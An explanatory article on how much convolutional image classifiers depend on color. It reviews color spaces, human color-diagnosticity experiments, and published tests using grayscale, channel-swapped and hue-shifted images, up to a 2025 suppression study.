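# Color bias in convolutional networks and color-based adversarial examples

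## Color in digital images, and what it means for a classifier to depend on it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "strawberry" or "fire engine". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn the task from labeled photographs. They learn to use color, among other cues, because it often goes with the class: ripe strawberries are red, and ships mostly have blue or gray around them. Color bias is the tendency of a classifier to rely on color when color and another cue, such as shape, point to different classes. A color-based adversarial example is an image that someone has recolored so that a classifier gives a wrong answer while a person still recognizes the object. Both raise the question of how far these networks depend on color, and when that dependence is a fault. Published measurements conflict, in part because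 researchers alter color in different ways and measure different effects.

### From pixels to a class

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, one each for red, green and blue (RGB). Files usually store these numbers on a scale from 0 to 255, but formulas are easier to read with a scale from 0 to 1. A network receives the photograph as a stack of three grids, called channels.

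The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters over this stack. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels has 27 weights, nine for each channel. At every position, the network multiplies each of the 27 numbers under the filter by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, typically sets negative results to zero, and writes the result into a new grid. A layer has dozens of filters, each of which produces one grid, and the next layer applies its own filters to those grids. The network shrinks the grids along the way, so later filters cover larger parts of the picture. The last layer turns what remains into one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the labeled photographs.

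The first layer of a convolutional network combines the red, green and blue channels of the image. A 3×3 filter with the same nine weights in each channel responds only to the sum of the three colors, in effect a grayscale image. A filter with positive weights for red and negative weights for green responds to the contrast between those colors. The standard design doesn't favor either kind of filter or separate color from shape in later layers. The training photographs determine how much the classifier depends on color.

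### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a classifier errs while a person still sees the original class. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe the usual search as finding the smallest change δ to an image x for which a classifier F gives F(x + δ) ≠ F(x). Researchers often fix a limit ε instead and allow any change within it. The most common limit applies separately to every channel of every pixel, so that |δ| ≤ ε for each value. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, about 3% of the range, and people rarely notice such a change.

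The ceiling is part of a threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the classifier. Some attackers have the classifier's weights and can calculate which change will increase its error the most, while others can only submit images and see its outputs.

Recoloring easily exceeds the limit on how much each pixel may change. Turning a pure yellow pixel pure blue shifts all three of its values by the full 255 steps, yet a yellow car painted blue is still a car. Hosseini and Poovendran therefore replace the limit with a requirement that people see the same object in the altered image x* while the classifier F's output changes. They write this as Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x), where Ω stands for human vision. A computer can check the condition on F, but the condition on Ω is a claim about human perception, and a recolored image is an adversarial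 example only if that claim holds.

### Hue, value and luminance

RGB is convenient for screens but awkward for describing a change of color, and most of the experiments on color dependence use some other description. The most common is HSV: hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the color wheel, in degrees, with red at 0, green at 120 and blue at 240. Saturation measures colorfulness, from 0 for gray to 1 for the purest color. Value is simply the largest of the three RGB numbers. OpenCV's *Color conversions*, a reference page for a widely used image-processing library, gives the formulas:

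- V = max(R, G, B)
- S = (V − min(R, G, B)) / V, or 0 for black
- H = 60(G − B) / (V − min(R, G, B)) where red is the largest component, with similar expressions starting from 120 for green and 240 for blue

Value is easy to mistake for brightness. The eye is much more sensitive to green light than to blue, so a better approximation weights the channels:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The International Telecommunication Union, ITU (2011), sets these weights in its standard for digital television, and OpenCV uses the same ones to turn a color image gray. Y is the luminance. (Strictly, engineers reserve that word for a sum over physical light intensities and call the sum over stored pixel values "luma", but the literature on classifiers says luminance.)

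A perceptual color space is designed so that equal distances between colors look like equal differences. CIELAB has one axis for lightness, L, and two for color, running roughly from green to red and from blue to yellow. CIELUV uses the same L but different color axes. L depends on a weighted sum much like the one above, with weights of about 0.213, 0.715 and 0.072, and ranges from 0 for black to 100 for white. Except for very dark colors, L is 116 times the cube root of that sum, minus 16.

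Rotating the hue of pure yellow, (1, 1, 0), by half the color wheel moves it from 60 to 240 degrees and produces pure blue, (0, 0, 1). HSV value is the largest component, so it stays at 1. Luminance falls from 0.299 + 0.587 = 0.886 to 0.114. An operation that changes only hue in HSV can therefore remove about seven eighths of a pixel's luminance.

| Color | RGB | Hue | HSV value | Luminance | CIELAB lightness |
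|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | (1, 1, 0) | 60° | 1 | 0.886 | 97 |
| Magenta | (1, 0, 1) | 300° | 1 | 0.413 | 60 |
| Blue | (0, 0, 1) | 240° | 1 | 0.114 | 32 |

In a whole picture, this changes the pattern of light and dark. If the yellow patch is on a mid-gray background with luminance 0.5, rotating the hue makes the patch darker than the background instead of lighter, because gray has no hue and stays the same. A rotation can also create an edge. Pure red has luminance 0.299, so it can't be distinguished by brightness from a gray of the same luminance, but rotating it to green raises its luminance to 0.587 and makes it stand out. Hosseini and Poovendran describe hue and saturation as decoupled from the object's structure, which they place in the value channel. That is correct for HSV value but not for brightness as people perceive it.

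Swapping channels has the same effect because it is a hue rotation. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, make unnaturally colored images by replacing the red channel with green, green with blue, and blue with red. This moves every hue by a third of the color wheel. Value and saturation do not change, because the largest and smallest of the three numbers at each pixel stay the same. Yellow becomes magenta and loses more than half its luminance. Singh and colleagues consider it an advantage that the swap preserves texture. Each channel stays intact in its new position, but the luminance pattern changes, so a classifier that errs on a swapped image may be reacting to wrong colors, to reversed light and dark, or to both.

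There are two ways to remove or change color while preserving luminance, and both have drawbacks. Converting to grayscale keeps luminance exactly, but it erases any edge between colors of equal luminance, such as pure red and a medium green, so it can remove some of the shape along with the color. Changing hue at fixed luminance is limited by the range of colors a screen can display. For example, the most colorful blue with the luminance of pure yellow is about (0.87, 0.87, 1), which is very pale, with a saturation of only 0.13. An experimenter who wants to give a strongly colored object a vivid new color therefore usually has to change its brightness too.

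### Sensitivity, reliance, bias, over-reliance

Researchers also mean different things by dependence on color, and a network can score high on one measure and low on another.

*Color sensitivity* is how often a classifier's answer changes when only the colors of an image change. *Color reliance* is how much accuracy the classifier loses when an experimenter removes or scrambles color information. *Color bias* is how often the classifier follows color in images where color suggests one class and another cue suggests a different one. The best-known bias claim about convolutional networks concerns texture against shape, and Singh and colleagues criticized that debate for leaving color out. *Over-reliance* is the use of color where the correct label does not depend on it, so that recoloring causes errors a person would not make.

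Suppose a classifier has learned to call yellow things bananas and green things cucumbers, and to go by shape when it sees any other color. It correctly labels 100 photographs of yellow bananas and green cucumbers. In grayscale it has to use shape, and it might get 95 right. Reliance, measured by removing color, is then only 5 points. If the bananas are instead made green and the cucumbers yellow, all 100 answers change and become wrong. Sensitivity on these images is 100%, and so is color bias, because every answer matches the color rather than the shape. Reliance also rises from 5 points to 100, but only because the experimenter swapped the colors instead of removing them. If everything is painted blue, the classifier uses shape again and sensitivity falls to 5%.

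Whether the classifier relies too much on color depends on the task, so it can't be judged from these figures alone. A green banana is still a banana, so the errors on exchanged colors are over-reliance. If the task were to separate ripe bananas from unripe ones, color would be most of what the label means. A good classifier would then drop to near chance in grayscale, and its reliance of almost 50 points would not be excessive.

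### What color does for human recognition

People might also follow a rule like the one about bananas and cucumbers, a possibility that Tanaka and Presnell (1999) had to rule out in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*. They expected color to help people recognize an object to the extent that the object has a characteristic color, a property they call color diagnosticity. To measure it, they gave 30 students the names of 48 objects, with ten seconds to list three perceptual features of each, and afterwards asked for each object's typical color. The high-diagnostic set consists of twelve objects for which nearly everyone listed the color first, including lemon, carrot, brick, fire engine and taxi. The low-diagnostic set includes dog, hammer, lamp and chair. Chair did not qualify as high-diagnostic even though nine students in ten gave brown as its typical color, because none had listed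 the color first, presumably since brown does not help to tell a chair from a table.

In a first test, the students read two names, such as "banana" and "cucumber", then pressed a key to show which one matched a picture. Color sped up their answers only for high-diagnostic objects. But someone who has just read the two names can prepare to answer "banana" at the first sight of yellow, without attending to shape. The naming experiment prevented this kind of preparation. Thirty-six students saw the 24 objects one at a time, each once in color and once in grayscale, and said the name aloud while a voice-operated switch recorded the delay. They had read the list of objects beforehand but could not know which one was coming.

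Over all objects, people named color images in 727 milliseconds and gray ones in 742, which is not a reliable difference. For the high-diagnostic set, the naming times that Tanaka and Presnell list for each object average 761 milliseconds in color and 805 in gray, a reliable gain. For the low-diagnostic set they average 694 in color and 681 in gray, so color gave no gain. Errors followed the same pattern. The effect varied among individual objects. People named carrots 139 milliseconds faster in color, but they named lettuce and taxis more slowly in color than in gray.

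Tanaka and Presnell tested wrong colors only in a later experiment, which Singh and colleagues describe as a naming test although it was a verification test. Thirty students read a name and then judged whether a picture matched it. The experiment used new low-diagnostic objects that took about as long to recognize in gray as the high-diagnostic ones, so that differences in how recognizable the shapes were could not explain the result. For high-diagnostic objects, the judgment took 612 milliseconds in natural (congruent) colors, 667 in gray and 718 in unnatural (incongruent) colors, such as a blue banana. For low-diagnostic objects, the times were 630, 635 and 662 milliseconds, which did not differ reliably. Errors across all objects rose from 2% in natural colors to 5% in unnatural ones. On average, a wrong color slows people down by about a tenth of a second on objects that have a characteristic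 color, but they still nearly always recognize the object.

Other studies support the effect, but not in every detail. *The role of color in object recognition*, a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants, estimates the benefit of color at 0.43 standard deviations for color-diagnostic objects and 0.18 for other objects, though the smaller effect was only marginally significant. Wurm, Legge and colleagues (1993), in *Color improves object recognition in normal and low vision*, found that people named foods faster in color, but the gain did not track color diagnosticity. Tanaka and Presnell reply that most foods have a characteristic color, so diagnosticity varies little among them and a correlation would be hard to detect. The benefit also depends on the task. In *The influence of color information*, color helped with objects that have no typical color when people had to verify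 the object itself, rather than its name or category.

These results have two weaknesses as a benchmark for networks. First, color mostly affects how quickly people recognize objects, but a standard network takes the same time on every image, so Singh and colleagues could compare only accuracy. Second, the wrong alternatives in the matching and verification tests differed from the target in shape as well as color, which makes a miscolored object easy to get right. This matters for adversarial examples because color may be what separates two classes with nearly the same shape. Tanaka and Presnell give the example of frogs and toads. Similarly, if someone turns a lemon green, the label "lemon" is hard to defend, and a classifier that answers "lime" gives the same answer a person would.

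## Testing trained networks on grayscale and channel-swapped images

The most direct way to measure color reliance is to train a network on ordinary photographs, fix its weights, and test it on photographs without color or with the wrong colors. Singh and colleagues did this with six labeled image datasets. CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 contain small pictures of everyday objects and animals. The other three require finer distinctions between 200 species of birds (CUB-200), 102 kinds of flowers (Oxford-Flowers) and 37 breeds of cats and dogs (Oxford-IIIT Pets). They tested the networks on images in natural colors, in grayscale, and with the red, green and blue channels swapped in rotation. Swapping channels changes luminance, which grayscale preserves, so changes in light and dark may cause part of any drop in accuracy on swapped images.

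### Six datasets and four ways of training

One of the networks, BagNet-9, processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ignores how they are arranged, so it can use color and fine texture but not overall shape. When trained from random starting weights, it did worse on grayscale images than on images in natural colors, and worse still on channel-swapped images. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network that can combine evidence from the whole picture, showed the same pattern, so BagNet-9's inability to use shape may not explain its reliance on color.

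Singh and colleagues trained ResNet-18 in four ways. They trained one version from scratch and started the other three from weights already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then fine-tuned these three (trained them further) on the new dataset. One was fine-tuned only on natural colors, and another on images with color jitter (random changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast). Thejitter for the third was combined with random channel swaps, and this version was then trained again on natural colors alone.

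The table gives percent accuracy on natural, gray and swapped test images, in that order. It corrects the labels of three Tiny ImageNet rows that the paper's appendix lists as "STL-10".

| Dataset | From scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained, color jitter | Pretrained, jitter and swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 70.3 / 64.1 / 52.5 | 88.1 / 80.6 / 73.5 | 88.0 / 83.3 / 80.9 | 87.2 / 84.0 / 85.2 |
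| Pets | 68.6 / 47.8 / 31.8 | 88.5 / 72.1 / 61.6 | 88.2 / 72.9 / 68.2 | 87.2 / 77.7 / 85.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.1 / 29.9 / 22.9 | 61.4 / 34.1 / 31.5 | 60.1 / 36.7 / 34.7 | 60.2 / 37.8 / 45.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.9 / 19.4 / 15.5 | 47.5 / 24.4 / 22.0 | 47.4 / 27.4 / 28.3 | 44.2 / 25.8 / 32.1 |
| CUB-200 birds | 61.4 / 12.4 / 6.0 | 77.4 / 31.0 / 17.6 | 75.1 / 38.9 / 34.1 | 71.5 / 45.4 / 69.9 |
| Flowers | 92.0 / 16.9 / 9.7 | 97.4 / 64.8 / 56.3 | 97.5 / 78.8 / 76.4 | 97.2 / 85.4 / 96.2 |

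The loss of accuracy on grayscale images varied widely by dataset. The network trained from scratch kept 91% of its accuracy on STL-10, 70% on Pets, about half on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and only about a fifth on the bird and flower datasets. Singh and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may matter, since STL-10 and Pets have the fewest. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network kept 51% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only 18% on Flowers, which has 102. The kind of class seems a likelier cause. Related flowers or birds can have much the same shape and differ mainly in color, whereas a ship and a cat differ in shape as well. Singh and colleagues also raise this possibility, with reference to color diagnosticity in people, but they did not break their results down by class.

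A large drop in accuracy on grayscale images does not by itself show that a network relies too much on color. A birdwatcher would also struggle to name some species from a gray photograph, and Singh and colleagues did not give people the same test.

Singh and colleagues also trained two other common networks, MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121, from scratch. Every network did best on natural images and worst on channel-swapped ones, and how much accuracy fell varied more between datasets than between networks. They conclude that color dependence comes more from the task than from the architecture.

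### What pretraining and recolored training images changed

Pretraining raised accuracy on all three versions of every dataset. Accuracy on gray flowers rose most, from 16.9% to 64.8%. Singh and colleagues take such gains as a sign of lower dependence on color, but that depends on whether one measures points lost or relative accuracy. On birds, the pretrained network lost 46 points in gray, nearly as many as the 49 lost by the network trained from scratch. Its relative accuracy was nevertheless twice as high, 40% compared with 20%, because it was more accurate on the color images. On STL-10, relative accuracy in gray was about 91% with or without pretraining.

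Color jitter improved accuracy on gray and swapped images for all six datasets. It cost at most 2.3 points on natural images.

Training on random channel swaps raised accuracy on swapped birds from 17.6% to 69.9%, less than two points below the network's accuracy on birds in natural colors. In gray, its accuracy was only 45.4%, 26 points below its accuracy in natural colors, so it still used color. It had probably stopped relying on particular hues but still used differences in color, such as the border between a bird's wing and its breast. On birds in natural colors, it was 6 points less accurate than a network with ordinary fine-tuning. The random swaps in training probably included the order used in the test, so the result does not show that the network could handle a color scheme it had never seen.

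### Which classes lose most

An average over a dataset can hide classes that fail almost completely. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) encountered this while developing a method to show what evidence a classifier uses, described in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The method searches, channel by channel, for the smallest part of an image that still produces the original answer. When they applied it to VGG16, a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet, it kept mostly yellow for school buses and mostly edges for minivans, often without the car's original color.

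To check this impression, they swapped the color channels of ImageNet's validation images, which the network had not trained on, and counted how many of its correct answers stayed correct. They averaged the results over both possible channel rotations, one of which turns a yellow bus roughly magenta and the other cyan. VGG16 still recognized 8.3% of the 42 school buses it had originally classified correctly, but 83.3% of the 21 minivans. In 80 of the 1,000 classes, it misclassified at least 75% of the images it had originally got right.

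The most affected classes are foods and dogs. After either swap, VGG16 no longer recognized any potpies or French loaves, and it still recognized only 1.4% of oranges. It also failed to recognize any redbones or Rhodesian ridgebacks, two reddish-brown dog breeds. In Tanaka and Presnell's experiments on people, "dog" was one of the objects without a diagnostic color. But ImageNet has many separate classes for dog breeds, and color can help distinguish them, so whether a color is diagnostic depends on which other classes the object could be confused with.

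The high scores at the other end of the list are harder to interpret. VGG16 still recognized every zebra, 97.7% of photocopiers, 98.7% of Sealyham terriers (a white breed) and 96.6% of Weimaraners (a gray one). Rotating hue has no effect on black, white or gray, so these animals and machines look almost the same after a swap, apart from their surroundings. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the classifier ignores their color. The counts are also small. VGG16 still recognized 15 of the 21 minivans under one rotation and 20 under the other.

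### Removing color, tinting and shifting hue

In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, De and Pedersen (2021) tried a wider range of changes. They took 49,101 color images from ImageNet's validation set, made 15 altered versions of each, and tested networks that others had already trained. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent. EfficientNet-B7 is the most recent of the four networks.

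| Network | Original | Saturation set to 0 | Hue set to 0 (red) | Blue channel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7 | 32.6 | 35.6 | 0.9 |
| VGG19 | 72.4 | 57.3 | 59.7 | 9.6 |
| ResNet | 78.3 | 67.4 | 67.6 | 18.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 61.6 |

De and Pedersen stress how much color matters. This holds for the older networks, but EfficientNet-B7 loses only 5 points without saturation. That result is closer to those of a 2025 study that removes color, texture and shape in turn and finds less reliance on color.

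The effect depends greatly on the type of change, and some changes affect more than color. Setting saturation to 0 in HSV turns each pixel gray, with a value equal to its largest RGB component. Pure yellow, pure blue and white all become white, so edges between them vanish. De and Pedersen describe spatial information as constant in these images, which isn't quite right. Keeping only the blue channel does much more damage because it also removes most of the luminance (a white pixel keeps 11%).

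De and Pedersen's results for other color spaces require similar care. ResNet lost 6 points when they set the green-red axis of CIELAB to 0, which removes that contrast. It lost 39 when they set Cr, the red-difference channel of the YCbCr video color space, to 0. They describe the altered YCbCr images as having yellow and cyan tinges, which suggests that they set the stored numbers to 0, although a neutral color is normally stored as 128. If so, they added a strong tint instead of removing a contrast. ResNet lost less than 2 points when they reduced each image to 64 colors, and about 7 when they limited the colors to those that newspaper printing can reproduce.

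Hue shifts change color more gradually. De and Pedersen studied them separately in *Effect of hue shift towards robustness of convolutional neural networks* (2022). In *Exploring Effects of Colour and Image Quality in Semantic Segmentation* (2022), De writes that shifts toward red or blue had a significant impact in the earlier classification results. He then tested networks that label every pixel of a scene, and they did worst with shifts around 180 degrees.

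In *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2023) shifted the hue of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in steps of 10 degrees around the full color wheel. Averaged over all shifts, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 33.1%, and ResNet-50's fell from 80.3% to 71.3%. With shifts of at most 30 degrees, accuracy averaged 50.1% for AlexNet and 78.2% for ResNet-50. Changing saturation did less harm, with an average relative loss of 4% across five networks. These are averages over fixed shifts, and an attacker who searches for the worst hue for each image can do more damage.

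Color sensitivity was higher than the accuracy losses suggest. ResNet-50 changed 20% of its answers across all hue shifts, although its accuracy fell by only 9 points. Many of the changed answers had already been wrong. The network kept 86% of its correct answers and 57% of its incorrect ones.

Mertens and colleagues attribute color sensitivity more to architecture than to training data, the reverse of what Singh and colleagues concluded. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with others trained on photographs of places or on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of artworks. The AlexNet results support their view, since the network kept between 43% and 45% of its answers regardless of training data. The ResNet-50 results do not, since that network kept 80% after training on ImageNet but 63% after training on the repainted images, a gap about as large as that between ResNet-50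 and the smaller ResNet-18. Mertens and colleagues also used large, varied collections, while Singh and colleagues used datasets ranging from ten easily distinguished classes to 200 species of birds. Both architecture and data affect color dependence, and which one appears to matter more depends on how widely each varies in the experiment.

In the preprint *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) took 50 images from each ImageNet class and blended each one with 27 uniform colors, using every combination of 0, 127 and 255 for red, green and blue. They used a transparency setting of 0.4, which left the original colors partly visible. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 51.7% with a green overlay and 49.3% with a magenta one. Hu and Shi suggest that green is so harmful because the training set contains many green pictures, but this doesn't explain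 why magenta is just as harmful. They also report that deeper networks are no more robust, but in their results ResNet-18 keeps 55% of its accuracy under the green overlay and ResNet-152 keeps 70%.

These numbers may be unreliable. AlexNet scores 71.6% on Hu and Shi's unaltered images but less than 57% in the other two studies, so Hu and Shi's sample probably includes pictures that the networks had trained on. Two of their tables also give different accuracies for ResNet-50, for example 79.4% in one and 64.1% in the other with a white overlay.

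### Do unfamiliar images explain the errors?

Researchers have found that networks make more mistakes on images that differ from their training data, including images altered by blur, noise and many other changes that have little to do with color. A network might therefore fail on a recolored picture simply because the picture is unusual, even if it does not treat color as evidence for any class.

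Singh and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing changes that disturb the images relatively little. For each image, they made a histogram of the intensities in each channel before and after the change. They then compared the two histograms with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For histograms P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where the sums run over the intensity levels. The result is 0 for identical histograms and grows as they overlap less. Averaged over channels and images, it was between 0.04 and 0.10 for grayscale and between 0.07 and 0.15 for the channel swap, depending on the dataset. For photographic negatives, which an earlier study of shape bias had used, it was between 0.27 and 0.34.

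By this measure, a swap changes an image less than a negative does, but it may still cause a network to make errors. The adversarial examples described in the previous section cause errors by changing each value by about 3% of its range, which barely alters the histograms. The measure also ignores which intensities occur together in a pixel. If an image is one third pure red, one third pure green and one third pure blue, rotating the channels recolors every pixel, but each channel still has one third of its pixels at full intensity, so the divergence is 0.

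Singh and colleagues suggest that networks may do better on gray images than on swapped ones because the histograms of gray images diverge less from those of the originals. But the size of the histogram change cannot account for all of their results. STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet have the same divergences, 0.06 for gray images and 0.10 for swapped ones, yet the network trained from scratch kept 91% of its accuracy on gray images from STL-10 and 47% on those from Tiny ImageNet.

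Hu and Shi's overlays provide a better control, although they did not present them as one. All 27 overlays reduce contrast by the same factor. A green overlay changes the red and blue channels exactly as a black overlay does, and the green channel exactly as a white overlay does. A magenta overlay does the opposite, so the divergences for green and magenta must add up to the same total as those for black and white. If only the changes in each channel mattered, the two pairs should do similar harm, but ResNet-50 averages about 50% on green and magenta and 81% on black and white. With the figures from Hu and Shi's other table, the averages are 49% and 68%, a smaller but still large gap. Much of the loss therefore comes from the tint rather than from lower contrast or changes in each channel alone.

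A strong green tint is itself unusual, however, and might cause errors without favoring any particular class. De and Pedersen report that networks mostly assigned blue-only images to underwater classes such as jellyfish, or to night scenes. When every hue was set to red, the networks favored meat market, pomegranate and red wine. An unusual tint alone would not explain why the errors go to classes with the matching color. De and Pedersen give no counts, though, so it is unclear how many of the errors follow this pattern.

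Wagner and colleagues applied the same channel swaps to school buses and minivans and tested the same network on both, so the difference between the two classes also counts against the explanation that unfamiliar images in general cause the errors. A magenta bus is arguably more unusual than a magenta van, but that is because buses in the training photographs were nearly always yellow. If the network fails for that reason, it has learned to associate the class with a particular color, which is a form of color reliance.

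### Testing in gray and training in gray

A network that learned from color photographs has never had to do without color. Testing it in gray shows how much its learned method of classification depends on color, along with any difficulty caused by unfamiliar images. Training a second network on gray images answers a different question, namely how much color adds once a network has had the chance to learn from everything else. Let A(color, gray) be the accuracy of a network trained in color and tested in gray, and so on. The loss in the usual test then splits into two parts:

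A(color, color) − A(color, gray) = [A(color, color) − A(gray, gray)] + [A(gray, gray) − A(color, gray)]

The first bracket measures the benefit of having color in the images. The second measures the loss from not training the network without color. If the second is large, the grayscale images contain useful information that the color-trained network does not use.

Singh and colleagues did not train a network on gray images alone, so their experiment does not measure A(gray, gray), but it does give a lower limit on the accuracy possible on gray images. After ordinary fine-tuning, the pretrained network scored 64.8% on gray flowers, 33 points below its accuracy in color. The version trained with jitter and channel swaps scored 85.4% on the same images. At least 21 of the 33 lost points were therefore recoverable without any color in the test images. For birds, at least 14 of the 46 lost points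 were recoverable, and for pets at least 6 of 16. A network trained only on gray images might do better.

Training on grayscale images is also a possible remedy. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) describes converting images to grayscale as a way to make a network ignore color entirely, with the drawback that color is an important cue in many tasks. Recoloring an image can still affect such a network's answers, because rotating hue also changes luminance.

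## Removing color, texture and shape in turn: the 2025 suppression study

Singh and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks often rely heavily on color. Five years later, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that networks trained on everyday photographs lose little accuracy without color. The paper mainly disputes the claim that these networks rely on texture rather than shape. The usual evidence for that claim comes from cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy a network loses, a method they call suppression. Their results compare the same network's reliance on color, shape and texture in the same photographs.

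### Two ways to weaken each cue

Each cue has two transformations, which lets Burgert and colleagues check that a result does not depend on the peculiarities of one of them.

| Cue | Main transformation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Patch Shuffle: cut the image into a grid of squares and rearrange them at random | Patch Rotation: rotate each square in place |
| Texture | Bilateral filter: average each pixel with nearby pixels of similar color, which keeps strong edges | Gaussian blur: average each pixel with all its neighbors |
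| Color | Grayscale | Channel Shuffle: put the red, green and blue channels in random order |

The grid size determines what kind of shape Patch Shuffle destroys. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up an object's outline but leaves large parts of the object whole, which Burgert and colleagues call global shape suppression. A 6 by 6 grid cuts a 224-pixel image into squares only about 37 pixels wide, so it also breaks up smaller parts, which they call local shape suppression.

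To check that each transformation removes what it should, the study applied the shape and texture transformations to 800 ImageNet photographs and computed two scores. The texture score averages the variance of brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy in fine detail. The shape score compares the image before and after the transformation, averaging the similarity of the edges and the correlation between the brightness gradients. A score of 1 means no loss. The bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52 and a shape score of 0.80, and Gaussian blur left 0.35 and 0.66. Patch Shuffle with the 6 by 6 grid left texture at 1.00 and shape at 0.18.

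Patch Shuffle adds fine detail by creating sharp lines where unrelated squares meet, but its texture score is still perfect because the formula caps the score at 1, which hides any increase. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these lines separately by copying them from the shuffled image onto the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18) scored 0.540 with the lines alone and 0.069 with the real shuffle, so the lines account for about half of the loss. Some of that half may still be a shape effect, since the lines also interrupt contours.

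Color has no such score. The four measures take a grayscale image as input, so they cannot detect a change of color or an edge between colors of equal luminance. Burgert and colleagues describe Channel Shuffle as leaving intensity unaltered, which is true if intensity means the average of the three channels or HSV value, but not if it means luminance.

### Correcting for guesses

Accuracy as a fraction of the original accuracy is hard to compare between datasets, because a network that has lost all useful information still gets some answers right by guessing. In a task with two equally common classes, a fall from 90% to 50% leaves a ratio of 0.56, although the network is now no better than a coin toss. For comparisons between datasets, Burgert and colleagues therefore subtract chance accuracy from both figures:

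relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

With C classes, A_chance is 1/C. The result is 1 if suppression has no effect and 0 if the network does no better than chance, so the two-class example scores 0.

The study's comparison with people, which uses a single set of images, gives the plain ratio instead. This choice barely affects the color figures. ResNet-50 kept 0.924 of its accuracy on gray images from 16 categories, or 0.919 after the correction.

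### People and networks on 16 categories

The test set for that comparison contains 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car and airplane. Every photograph came in five versions: the original, one with global shape suppression, one with local shape suppression, one with weakened texture and one in grayscale. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any photograph. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. The participant then chose one of 16 category names from a grid or pressed a button marked "not clear".

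The networks classified the same images. They assign probabilities to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the classes within each category, such as all the dog breeds. They counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 0.5.

The table shows the fraction of their accuracy that people and some of the 12 networks kept. CLIP ViT is a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, and it was trained on 400 million images paired with text.

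| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Color | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 | 95.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 | 93.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 | 94.0% |
| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 | 85.6% |
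| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.437 | 0.815 | 0.891 | 87.4% |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.795 | 0.217 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 88.1% |
| CLIP ViT | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 | 93.6% |

Converting images to grayscale reduced accuracy the least for people and for every network except ConvMixer, which lost more without color than with global shape disrupted. Among the convolutional networks, EfficientNet lost about 1% of its accuracy in grayscale, while MobileNetV3 lost 14%. A modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy ResNet-50 kept when local shape was suppressed, but raised the share it kept without color only from 0.924 to 0.948.

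Part of the networks' loss comes from the 0.5 threshold. A network that ranks "boat" first in a gray image, but with a probability of 0.45, counts as wrong, while a person who is only fairly sure and clicks on "boat" counts as right. Burgert and colleagues also scored three networks by their top-ranked category. By this measure, ResNet-50 kept 0.944 with basic training and 0.965 with modern training, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 0.984. The threshold therefore accounted for between a quarter and a half of these networks' apparent loss.

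People had no measurable loss of accuracy in gray. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) found much the same on 16 categories, with accuracy falling by 4.81% on average for three networks and by 1.88% for people, which was not a reliable difference. Tanaka and Presnell found that people named some color images faster, but this does not conflict with these results because Burgert and colleagues compared only accuracy. People got 97% of the original images right, so color could improve their accuracy only slightly.

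### A thousand classes, and color on its own

An average over 16 categories could hide classes that depend on color, so Burgert and colleagues also computed relative accuracy for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ResNet-50's relative accuracy averaged 0.24 under local shape suppression and 0.62 under texture suppression. Suppressing local shape reduced accuracy more than removing color did in 94.2% of classes, and suppressing texture did so in 77.6%. In the remaining 22.4%, removing color reduced accuracy at least as much as suppressing texture.

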